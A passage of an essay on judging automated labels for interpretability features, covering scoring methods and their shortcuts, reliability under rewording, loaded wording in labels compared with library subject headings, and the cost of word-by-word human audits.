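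| Responsiveness | Whether existing texts that fit the label activate the feature more than those that don't | The label has little to do with the activity |
| Purity | Whether the strongest activations occur only on texts that fit the label | The feature also responds to something else |
| Faithfulness | Whether changing the feature's activity makes the model write about the concept | The feature does not influence the output as the label suggests |

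One score is not enough to judge a label. For example, a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" was labeled "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because the label is close to the pattern, but clarity was low because a model asked to write about belts produces sentences about clothing. In a similar case from *SAEExplainer*, Neuronpedia described a feature as web development instructions, but texts written to that description did not activate it at all. The feature responded to material about one programming language, Dart.

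Puri and colleagues also examined labels for Llama 3.1 8B written by an explainer trained on labels with high simulation scores. Many of these labels had low purity. The 10 percent with the best simulation scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse than average on purity. An explainer trained to do well on one test may therefore learn to write labels that suit that test.

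Generated examples reflect the assumptions of the model that writes them. Suppose a feature responds to AAE but is labeled "ungrammatical slang." A model asked to write ungrammatical slang might write mostly AAE. The feature would respond and clarity would be high, although a fair sample of ungrammatical slang would have shown that the label is too broad. Generated examples also cannot expose a label that is too narrow, as Oikarinen and colleagues point out. If a feature responds to all weddings but is labeled "church weddings," texts generated from the label will activate it every time.

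*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests each proposed label for a neuron by generating images from it with a text-to-image model and measuring how often they strongly activate the neuron. For one neuron, the rate was 98 percent for "Curly Dense Coat" but only 26 percent for "Small Round Beards", so the second label was probably wrong, even though both labels came from images that strongly activated the neuron. On ResNet-50, the method's labels averaged 86 percent, compared with 58 percent for labels from CLIP-Dissect. Some of this lead comes from the method's use of the same kind of test to remove bad labels.

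Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the image generator's training data may influence the result. For example, the label "gang members" could easily pass the test for a feature that activates on young men in a street. A generator prompted for gang members would probably produce pictures of young men in a street, which would activate the feature. The test would then confirm a stereotype shared by the generator and the labeler. A researcher could check for this by also generating "chess club members in a street" or "students on their way home". If those pictures activated the feature just as strongly, its activity could be explained without any reference to gangs.

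Puri and colleagues warn that the model rating the texts may, like explainers, name other languages but not English. It would then not lower a label's score for leaving out "English."

### Scores that do not depend on the label

A score is evidence about a label only if a worse label would have scored lower. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that some test data can be scored without any label. Neuronpedia stores fuzzing tests for features of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. The active examples in these tests are 17-token excerpts, cut so that the strongest activation is usually on the ninth token. In the incorrect examples, the marks almost never fall on that token, so a scorer can usually identify them from the position of the marks alone.

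Chen tried a rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked. On 500 random features, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models given the labels. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software, and the result depends partly on that reconstruction. If the marks in the incorrect examples instead fell at random, the rule would score 0.880, which is not clearly better than the language models. But a rule that only counts the marks, and needs no assumption about their position, scored 0.969.

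The language models may not have used these shortcuts. When the middle token was unmarked in a correct example, they usually still answered "yes", as they would if they were reading the label, but there were only 11 such examples for each model. Chen also compared simulation scores on the stored excerpts with scores on longer excerpts cut at random positions. Scores were lower on the new excerpts, but the order of the features was similar, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The shortcuts therefore make the level of a score hard to interpret, but they don't show that published rankings are wrong.

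On the new excerpts, the scorer clearly used the labels. Chen's main scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers instead of writing text. Its predictions correlated with the recorded activity at an average of 0.331 when it had the right labels and 0.013 when it had labels from other features. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019. Chen recommends cutting excerpts at random positions, marking correct and incorrect examples in the same way, and publishing the score of the best rule that ignores the label.

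Chen found another flaw, which can reward unwarranted detail. In the current version of Paulo and colleagues' software, 10 of the 50 active test examples for every feature were also shown to the explainer. If those 10 happened to mention churches, the label "church weddings" would get credit for describing them again.

Even a score that depends on the label does not show that the model has learned the concept. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In many settings, labels for these features scored about as well as labels for features of trained models. Some patterns in text evidently produce describable features even in a network that has learned nothing. A label such as "understanding of irony" could therefore score well even if the idea of "understanding"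 came entirely from the labeler. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) proposes two ways to judge features without labels. These avoid the scorer's assumptions, but they do not test a label's wording.

### What happens when the wording changes

The most direct evidence on wording comes from an experiment by van der Ben and colleagues. Gemini Flash wrote three paraphrases of each label, changing the vocabulary and sentence structure but keeping the meaning, and then scored the original and the paraphrases on the same passages. In other experiments, the researchers changed the explainer or the examples it received.

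They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which compares lasting differences between features with changes in the score of the same feature:

reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

If the variance in scores between features is 0.04 and rewording adds 0.01, reliability is 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.80. The table gives results for features of two language models, Pythia 160M first and then Apertus 8B.

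| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |
| The explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| The examples drawn | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |

Simulation and detection scores hardly changed when Gemini Flash reworded the labels. Switching the explainer between Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini changed the scores more, especially for simulation. Both explainers had the same examples, so their labels must have differed in substance and not only in style. Drawing different examples changed the scores most. A feature that scored well with one set of ten examples often scored poorly with another, so it is risky to judge a labeler's wording from a single set.

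The high figures for rewording are reassuring for anyone comparing explainers, because an explainer that writes "terms for relatives" will not lose to one that writes "family words" merely on style. But a test that ignores style will probably ignore connotation too, so the figures also suggest that these scores could not favor a fair word over an unfair one that covers the same cases.

However, the experiment does not establish the second reading. The instructions told Gemini Flash to keep exactly the same meaning, so its paraphrases were unlikely to replace a neutral word with an insulting one. It also judged its own paraphrases. A model that treats "youths" and "young men" as interchangeable may swap them when paraphrasing and then score them alike, even if British readers hear a difference. Van der Ben and colleagues concede that using one model for both tasks may have made the scores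 look more stable than they are, and suggest using a different model to write the paraphrases.

Fuzzing scores changed a great deal, and van der Ben and colleagues conclude that fuzzing responds to surface wording instead of meaning. That is possible, but the estimates are imprecise (the plausible range for Pythia runs from 0.03 to 0.50), and fuzzing scores may also vary when the wording stays the same. Scoring an identical label several times would show how much of the change is noise. The result is also hard to reconcile with Paulo and colleagues' finding that fuzzing came closest to human ratings, although the two studies used different models and passages. In any case, a score that changes with every synonym is no more useful for detecting an insult than one that never changes.

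A change to the experiment could test the effect of connotation. Researchers could write versions of labels about people that differ in one loaded word, such as "young men in a street", "youths in a street" and "lads in a street". Several scorers would then use each version to predict the feature's activity on the same pictures, including some that show trouble and some that show friends laughing. Equal scores would confirm that scoring cannot be used to choose between the words. If a scorer given the "youths" label predicted activity mainly on the pictures of trouble, its mistakes would reveal what it associates with the word. Researchers could use that information when deciding whether to rely on the scorer for thousands of other labels.

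## What a neutral or checkable label would require

A scorer that treats "youths" and "young men" alike gives no reason to prefer either term. People who want a fairer label may want it to be neutral or checkable. A label is neutral if its words take no side and express no judgment, and checkable if other people can test each of its claims. A checkable label can still turn out to be false when tested.

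### Neither property guarantees the other

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) reproduces a published label, "Mentions of notable locations, organizations, or events, particularly in various contexts." The label expresses no judgment, but it fits so many texts that hardly any result could show it to be wrong. It still passed both of the paper's automatic tests, one of which required only that texts written to fit the label activate the feature more, on average, than unrelated texts.

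"Sloppy Black English" has the opposite problem, since it can pass every test on African American English (AAE) and still be contemptuous.

A stricter rule would require every word to pass its own test. This rule would remove "sloppy", because no record of a feature's activity could confirm it, but would keep "youths", because besides any connotation the word states an age that a test can confirm. Researchers can check whether a word is neutral only by asking readers, and the result holds only for those readers at that time.

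### The heading "Illegal aliens"

Librarians face the same problem with subject headings, the standard phrases a catalog uses to list books by topic. In 2014, Dartmouth College students found the heading "Illegal aliens" and began a campaign against it, according to Roll Call's *Library of Congress to Stop Using Term ‘Illegal Aliens’* (2016). Two years later, the Library of Congress, whose headings thousands of local libraries rely on, agreed to change it.

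In a statement quoted in Small Town Immigration's *Library of Congress to Cancel the Subject Heading “Illegal Aliens”* (2016), the Library said it was changing the heading "Aliens" because people often misunderstood it, and "illegal aliens" because the phrase had become pejorative. Readers had the wrong idea of what "Aliens" covered, which is a fault of extension. The fault in "illegal aliens" is its connotation, which would remain even if every reader knew exactly which books the heading covered.

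The Library planned to replace "Illegal aliens" with two headings, "Noncitizens" and "Unauthorized immigration", which catalogers could assign together. Roll Call reported that about 6,900 records would need revision. Congress blocked the change, according to the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee Libraries. When the Library went ahead in November 2021, the second heading was "Illegal immigration", so the word "illegal" stayed in the catalog but now described an act rather than a person. The American Library Association's *ALA Welcomes Removal of Offensive ‘Illegal aliens’ Subject Headings* (2021) called the old terms "outdated and dehumanizing".

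The new wording is less precise. A book about lawful immigrants' opinions of illegal immigration could get the same two headings as a book about people living in a country illegally.

Feature labels raise the same choice. One CLIP neuron, for example, has been called both "immigration" and "illegal immigration". But no office decides on the wording of feature labels. Neuronpedia lets visitors vote on a label or add another, but this doesn't change the same word in thousands of other labels. Replacing a word throughout a directory would be easy, but models already trained on the old labels, like those in the SAEVerbalizer study, would keep using the old word.

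### Keeping to observable terms

One response is to allow only words for things that anyone can point to in the inputs. A labeler who follows this rule cannot write "gang members", and two labelers with the same evidence should write similar labels.

*Semantic Regexes* (2025) turns this idea into a small formal language for text features. A label can specify an exact string, the forms of a word or a category of meaning, and can limit any of these to a certain kind of text. The first two leave little room for opinion, but the labeler still has to choose a name for a category, for example "crime" rather than "policing".

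Gur-Arieh and colleagues take the words from the model itself. Their simplest method multiplies a feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to turn its internal state into a score for each possible next token. The tokens with the highest scores are the ones the feature promotes. A second method raises the feature's activity while the model reads 32 random excerpts and records which tokens' scores change most. In both cases, GPT-4o mini summarizes the tokens in a label.

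To test the labels, the researchers had the model write three sets of texts, one with the labeled feature raised and two with unrelated features raised. A language model then chose the set that matched the label, with a one in three chance of guessing correctly. For one group of Gemma 2 2B features, it chose correctly for 49.2 percent of the labels based on top-activating examples and 56.5 percent of those based on promoted tokens. The labels based on examples usually described the inputs better. One feature was active on sentences about business competition and promoted words about war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war", so a label that described only the inputs or only the promoted words would mislead.

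The researchers also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features.

| How the two labels were related | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that together describe the feature | 23% |
| The label from promoted tokens was more general | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

They included only labels that had passed both automatic tests, so disagreement may be more common among features in general.

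Labels from promoted tokens do not depend on which texts are in a corpus, so a chance run of texts about churches cannot affect them. They also need less than a hundredth of the computation, by the paper's estimate for Gemma 2 2B. But GPT-4o mini still chooses the final wording, and the label can inherit the model's associations. If a feature is active on posts about a neighborhood and promotes "gang", the label "gangs" is correct for the feature's output but unfair as a description of the posts. Readers therefore need to know whether a label describes a feature's output or the texts that activate it.

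Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, list the tokens a feature promotes instead of using an explainer to describe it. One feature of Gemma 2 9B promotes "trusted" and "Trust" but also "distrust" and "mistrust", a contrast that the label "trust" would hide. Another promotes "your" and its Thai, Lithuanian and Korean equivalents, a range of languages that most labels leave out.

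Only about a quarter of Gemma 2's features passed Liu and Deng's test for a coherent list of tokens. This figure depends heavily on the cut-offs, which they set at one layer's median for each of three criteria, so no more than half of that layer's features could have passed. One criterion is similar spelling, which counts against a feature whose tokens are related only in meaning. A bare list of tokens would probably not explain the other three quarters, but they may still have a meaning that can be described.

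The main weakness of observable terms is that labelers must still choose which observations to mention. The workers who wrote "Asian baby" for some photographs and "baby" for others described only what they could see. Some features may also need a word for something that no single token shows, such as sarcasm or deception.

### Disclosing who wrote the label

If every description leaves something out, knowing who made the choices may help readers more than a promise of neutrality. In 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed that language datasets come with data statements, which record why the texts were selected, which varieties of a language they contain, and who the speakers and annotators were. In 2021, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran and colleagues recommended releasing each annotator's answers, because a majority vote can hide a group that consistently disagrees. Orlikowski and colleagues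 needed such individual ratings to measure how little demographics explain.

A checkable feature label would come with a record of the explainer, its instructions, the excerpts it received and every label proposed. Readers need the instructions to interpret the label's wording. The prompt in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) requires one short sentence about what a neuron "activates for", based on up to five top-activating samples, with "no hedging". A reader who knows this will not take a missing "mostly" as evidence that the neuron responds to nothing else. That paper's pipeline already stores each description with its examples and test results, so adding the prompt and the date would take little work.

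Recording how a label was produced does not correct it. The label "gang members" is just as unsupported when its author is named, and someone who sees only a list of search results will not see the record. Personal details about human labelers predict their answers only weakly, and publishing those details could identify people in a small team. A language model's name is even less informative about whose use of words the model follows. The record is most useful to a researcher who wants to repeat the labeling with a different explainer or prompt and see which words change.

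### Treating labels as index tags

Some of these worries would disappear if labels were only tags for finding features. Every feature already has a number that identifies it exactly, so the label would only have to help a researcher remember which page to open. Even a crude label could do that, and the examples and statistics on the page would give the real description.

Many current labels work badly as index tags. In the set that McCann examined, 101 features share the label "plural nouns." Library subject headings are also index tags, and they can insult some readers even when they lead them to the right shelf. In the library dispute, Dartmouth students came across the heading "Illegal aliens" while using the catalog for its intended purpose.

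Library catalogs also offer a partial solution, the cross-reference, which sends a reader from a term the catalog does not use to the one it does. A feature directory could let "youths", "teenagers" and "young men" all lead to the same feature while displaying only one of them. Users would find the feature whichever of these terms they typed, but someone would still have to choose which one to display.

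### Doing without words

A more radical response is to drop the label and test whether people can predict a feature's activity from examples. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* argues that a feature can be interpretable even if its meaning has no short name. In its main test, a person sees five excerpts of 32 tokens. Four activate the feature, and the person has to find the fifth, the intruder, which activates only other features. Random guessing would find it 20 percent of the time.

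The researchers took the test themselves on 56 features and were right 65 percent of the time on average. If they guessed at random whenever they didn't recognize the intruder, they recognized it about 56 percent of the time, since 0.56 + 0.44 × 0.20 = 0.65. They scored below 30 percent on one feature in seven. In a comparison of 40 features, two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87, although each feature had only three to five questions.

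Similar tests exist for images. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), participants used two sets of nine reference images to decide which of two new images strongly activated a unit. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) comes closer to testing a single word. Participants saw two copies of the same image, each with a different part covered, and chose the one they thought would keep the unit more active. For example, if the image were a photograph of a young man in a street, one copy could cover his hooded top and the other a patch of wall. Participants could show by their choice that they expected the top to matter, without anyone writing "hooded" or "youth".

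These tests remove the labeler's words but not necessarily the assumptions. A participant who thinks "gang" when looking at the reference photographs may still choose the right image every time. Two participants can also succeed for different reasons, one by noticing young men and the other by noticing streets. And without words, nobody can search 16,384 features or tell a colleague what one of them does. The tests are better suited to deciding which features are worth labeling than to replacing labels.

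### Several labels, or a guaranteed set

Other methods still use words but don't look for a single best label. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* gives each feature five labels, which can name church weddings and temple weddings separately if both are among the feature's strongest excerpts. Several labels could also expose marking. If a feature were labeled both "weddings" and "Hindu weddings", readers would see that the labeler treats one kind of wedding as the default.

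The method does not make the individual labels more reliable. For GPT-2 XL, its five labels scored an average of 0.65, almost the same as the 0.64 for OpenAI's single labels. Each additional label could also include an unsupported detail.

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) presents a method, Bootstrap Explanation, that produces a set of candidate labels with a mathematical guarantee. The method draws images at random from the original collection, allowing repeats, and runs an existing labeling program on them. It does this 100 times, then adds labels to the set, most frequent first, until they account for at least 95 runs. If the program returned "man" 60 times, "person" 25 times, "hood" 12 times and "road" three times, the set would be "man", "person" and "hood", which together account for 97 runs.

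If the right label were not in this set, the program could have chosen it in at most the three remaining runs. If the 100 runs were independent, even a program that was right only one time in ten would do that badly less than 1 percent of the time, which is the basis for the guarantee. But the runs all draw on the same images. If the original collection contains no older men, none of the 100 new collections will, and no run can reveal that the neuron responds to them too.

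The guarantee also depends on two assumptions that matter for wording. The right label must be on the program's list, so the method cannot help when the list has no word for a garment or a custom. The right label must also fit the neuron better than every other label by some margin. "Youth" and "young man" apply to nearly the same photographs, so neither can have much of a margin over the other, and the guarantee does not cover the choice between them.

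Yan and colleagues' analysis also shows why rare concepts are hard to label. For one common measure of fit, their formula implies that reaching the same precision takes about 250 times as many images for a concept present in one image in a thousand as for one present in half the images. A collection large enough to identify a neuron for shirts may therefore be far too small to identify one that responds to one region's wedding clothes.

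### Revising a label with counterexamples

Bills and colleagues (2023) found that labels scored better when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its label based on the neuron's responses to them. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that repeats this step. For each proposed label, the system writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It runs them through the model and uses the failures to propose a better label.

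One feature was first labeled as expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. All four revised labels identified informal French. The first label had described the topic but missed the way people were writing, and this kind of mistake matters most for dialect and language. The revisions also kept the reference to technology, but the published results do not show whether it belongs there. Testing the feature on informal French about cooking and formal French about computers would check the two parts separately.

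The overall results are less convincing than this example. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ranked each original label against up to four revisions on seven measures. A revision came first for 64 percent of features with GPT-4o mini, 79 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 percent with Claude 4 Sonnet. If all five labels were equally good and their scores varied independently, one of the four revisions would come first 80 percent of the time. Revisions of the same label resemble one another, which lowers that figure, but the win rates alone are still weak evidence of improvement.

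The tests also seem unstable. Two revised labels for the French feature mean almost the same thing, but texts written for one activated the feature much more than the comparison texts (an effect size of 2.24), while texts written for the other activated it less (−0.72). The system writes new texts for each label, so the difference probably comes from the texts rather than the labels.

Revision can also get stuck on the first idea. Zaigrajew and colleagues report that once weightlifting scored well, their language model kept proposing near-duplicates such as "dumbbell" and "barbell" and neglected other things the neuron might respond to. In *NeuronScope* (2026), revision raised scores by about 0.05 to 0.10, but it worked within groups of examples that the system had already formed. Activity is the only feedback in all these systems, so it creates no pressure to replace an insulting word that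 predicts activity well.

### Auditing one label word by word

An auditor can combine parts of these methods to test every word of a label, which none of them does alone. Suppose a text feature were labeled "angry urban youths complaining about police". Each word is a claim about the feature, and the auditor can test it with a pair of sentences that differ in one word.

| Word | What it claims | Sentence that fits | Sentence that does not |
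|---|---|---|---|
| "Angry" | The writer is angry | The police stopped me again and I'm furious. | The police stopped me again and I'm relaxed. |
| "Urban" | The setting is a city | The police stopped me again in the city. | The police stopped me again in the woods. |
| "Youths" | The people are young | I'm 17 and the police stopped me again. | I'm 71 and the police stopped me again. |
| "Complaining" | The writer objects | The police stopped me again for no reason. | The police stopped me again for good reason. |
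| "Police" | The text is about the police | The police stopped me again. | The guard stopped me again. |

If a word is right, the feature should be clearly more active on the first sentence of each pair than on the second. One pair is not enough, because the feature might react to an accident of phrasing. With six pairs per word, a word that made no difference would pass all six by luck once in 64 times. Across five such words, the chance that at least one would pass by luck is about 8 percent.

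If the feature is equally active on both sentences in each of the first four rows but inactive on the sentence about the guard, "police" is the only word in the label that the test supports. If the feature is also inactive on "The police held a concert", a better label would be "being stopped by the police". The word "stopped" is new, so it needs to be tested with its own sentence pairs.

This result would remove from the label every claim about who the people are and how they feel. The original excerpts may well have come from angry young people in cities, which would explain the label but not justify it. If the feature had responded to the 17-year-old and not the 71-year-old, the label would need to mention age, and the researchers would still have to choose between "youths" and "teenagers". "Urban" is also a difficult word to use because some American readers take it as a hint about race.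 Researchers could test whether the feature responds to the dialect by using pairs of texts with the same meaning in AAE and standard English, but they would have to ask readers what they take "urban" to mean.

The next step is to repeat the pairs in other languages, using the local word for police, and to vary the person stopped, who could be a woman, a tourist or a truck driver. If the feature responds only in English, the label should include that limit.

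Several people with different experience of the topic would also write their own labels from the original excerpts, without seeing the machine's label or each other's. A police officer might write "routine stops", and someone the police stop every month might write "police harassment". Both could be describing the same excerpts, and nobody could tell from the feature's activity which label is fairer. "Being stopped by the police" avoids the dispute by leaving out whether the stops were justified. Some readers will object to that omission too, which is a good reason to publish all the labels.

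A different group would then use the final label to make predictions. The human evaluation in *SAEExplainer* is a suitable design. Participants see a label and two texts with similar meanings, only one of which activates the feature, and choose the text that fits the label. The researchers hide the method that produced the label, the feature's number and the right answer, and shuffle the order. Both texts should have the same length and layout, because Chen showed that a rule can otherwise pick the right answer without using the label.

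The published record would include the label, the explainer and its version, the full prompt, the corpus, the date, the languages tested, the sentence pairs with their activations, and each person's answers. A reader who doubted "stopped" could then rerun its six pairs in a few minutes.

### What is affordable for 16,384 features

Running the network produces the activity measurements, so people are needed only to check the sentences, write labels, make predictions and judge words. The numbers below are rough estimates for a five-word label.

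| Task | Calculation | Judgments per feature |
|---|---|---|
| Check that each pair differs only as intended | 5 words × 6 pairs | 30 |
| Check the pairs in two more languages | 30 pairs × 2 languages | 60 |
| Write a label without seeing any other | 4 people | 4 |
| Predict activity from the final label | 3 people × 10 choices | 30 |
| Judge the connotation of doubtful words | 8 readers × 2 words | 16 |
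| Total | | 140 |

MILAN's annotators spent about 30 seconds on each label. At that speed, 140 judgments for one feature would take 70 minutes. Doing this for 16,384 features, the size of the sparse autoencoders in several of the studies above, would require 2.3 million judgments and about 19,100 hours, which would cost about $382,000 at $20 an hour. A large company could pay this for one layer of one model, but few university groups could.

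Automatic testing is far cheaper than human auditing. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured a cost of $0.0061 per feature with GPT-4o mini, or about $100 for all 16,384 features. For GPT-5.4, the most expensive model they considered, they estimate $0.124 per feature, or about $2,000 in total. This estimate may be too low, because their estimate for GPT-4o mini, made the same way, was less than a third of the measured cost. Even at three times the estimate, using GPT-5.4 to write and test sentence pairs for every feature would cost less than having people audit 300 features.

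A realistic plan would therefore run the automatic tests on every label and reserve the full audit for two groups. The first is labels that mention people, dialects, nationalities, religions or crime, which would number about 820 if they made up 5 percent of the total. The second is a random sample of 300 from the rest, because a label such as "faces and apes" can contain a veiled reference to people that a search for such words would miss. If a fifth of the labels in the sample contained an unsupported word, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points. Together, the two groups would need about 157,000 judgments, 1,300 hours and $26,000.

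Some checks depend only on the word used, so they don't have to be repeated for each feature. For example, one survey could test whether "youths" sounds hostile to British readers, and the result would apply to every label that contains the word. If it does, the directory could replace the word throughout, as the Library of Congress did with "Aliens". It could also record the date of the survey so that others know when to repeat it.
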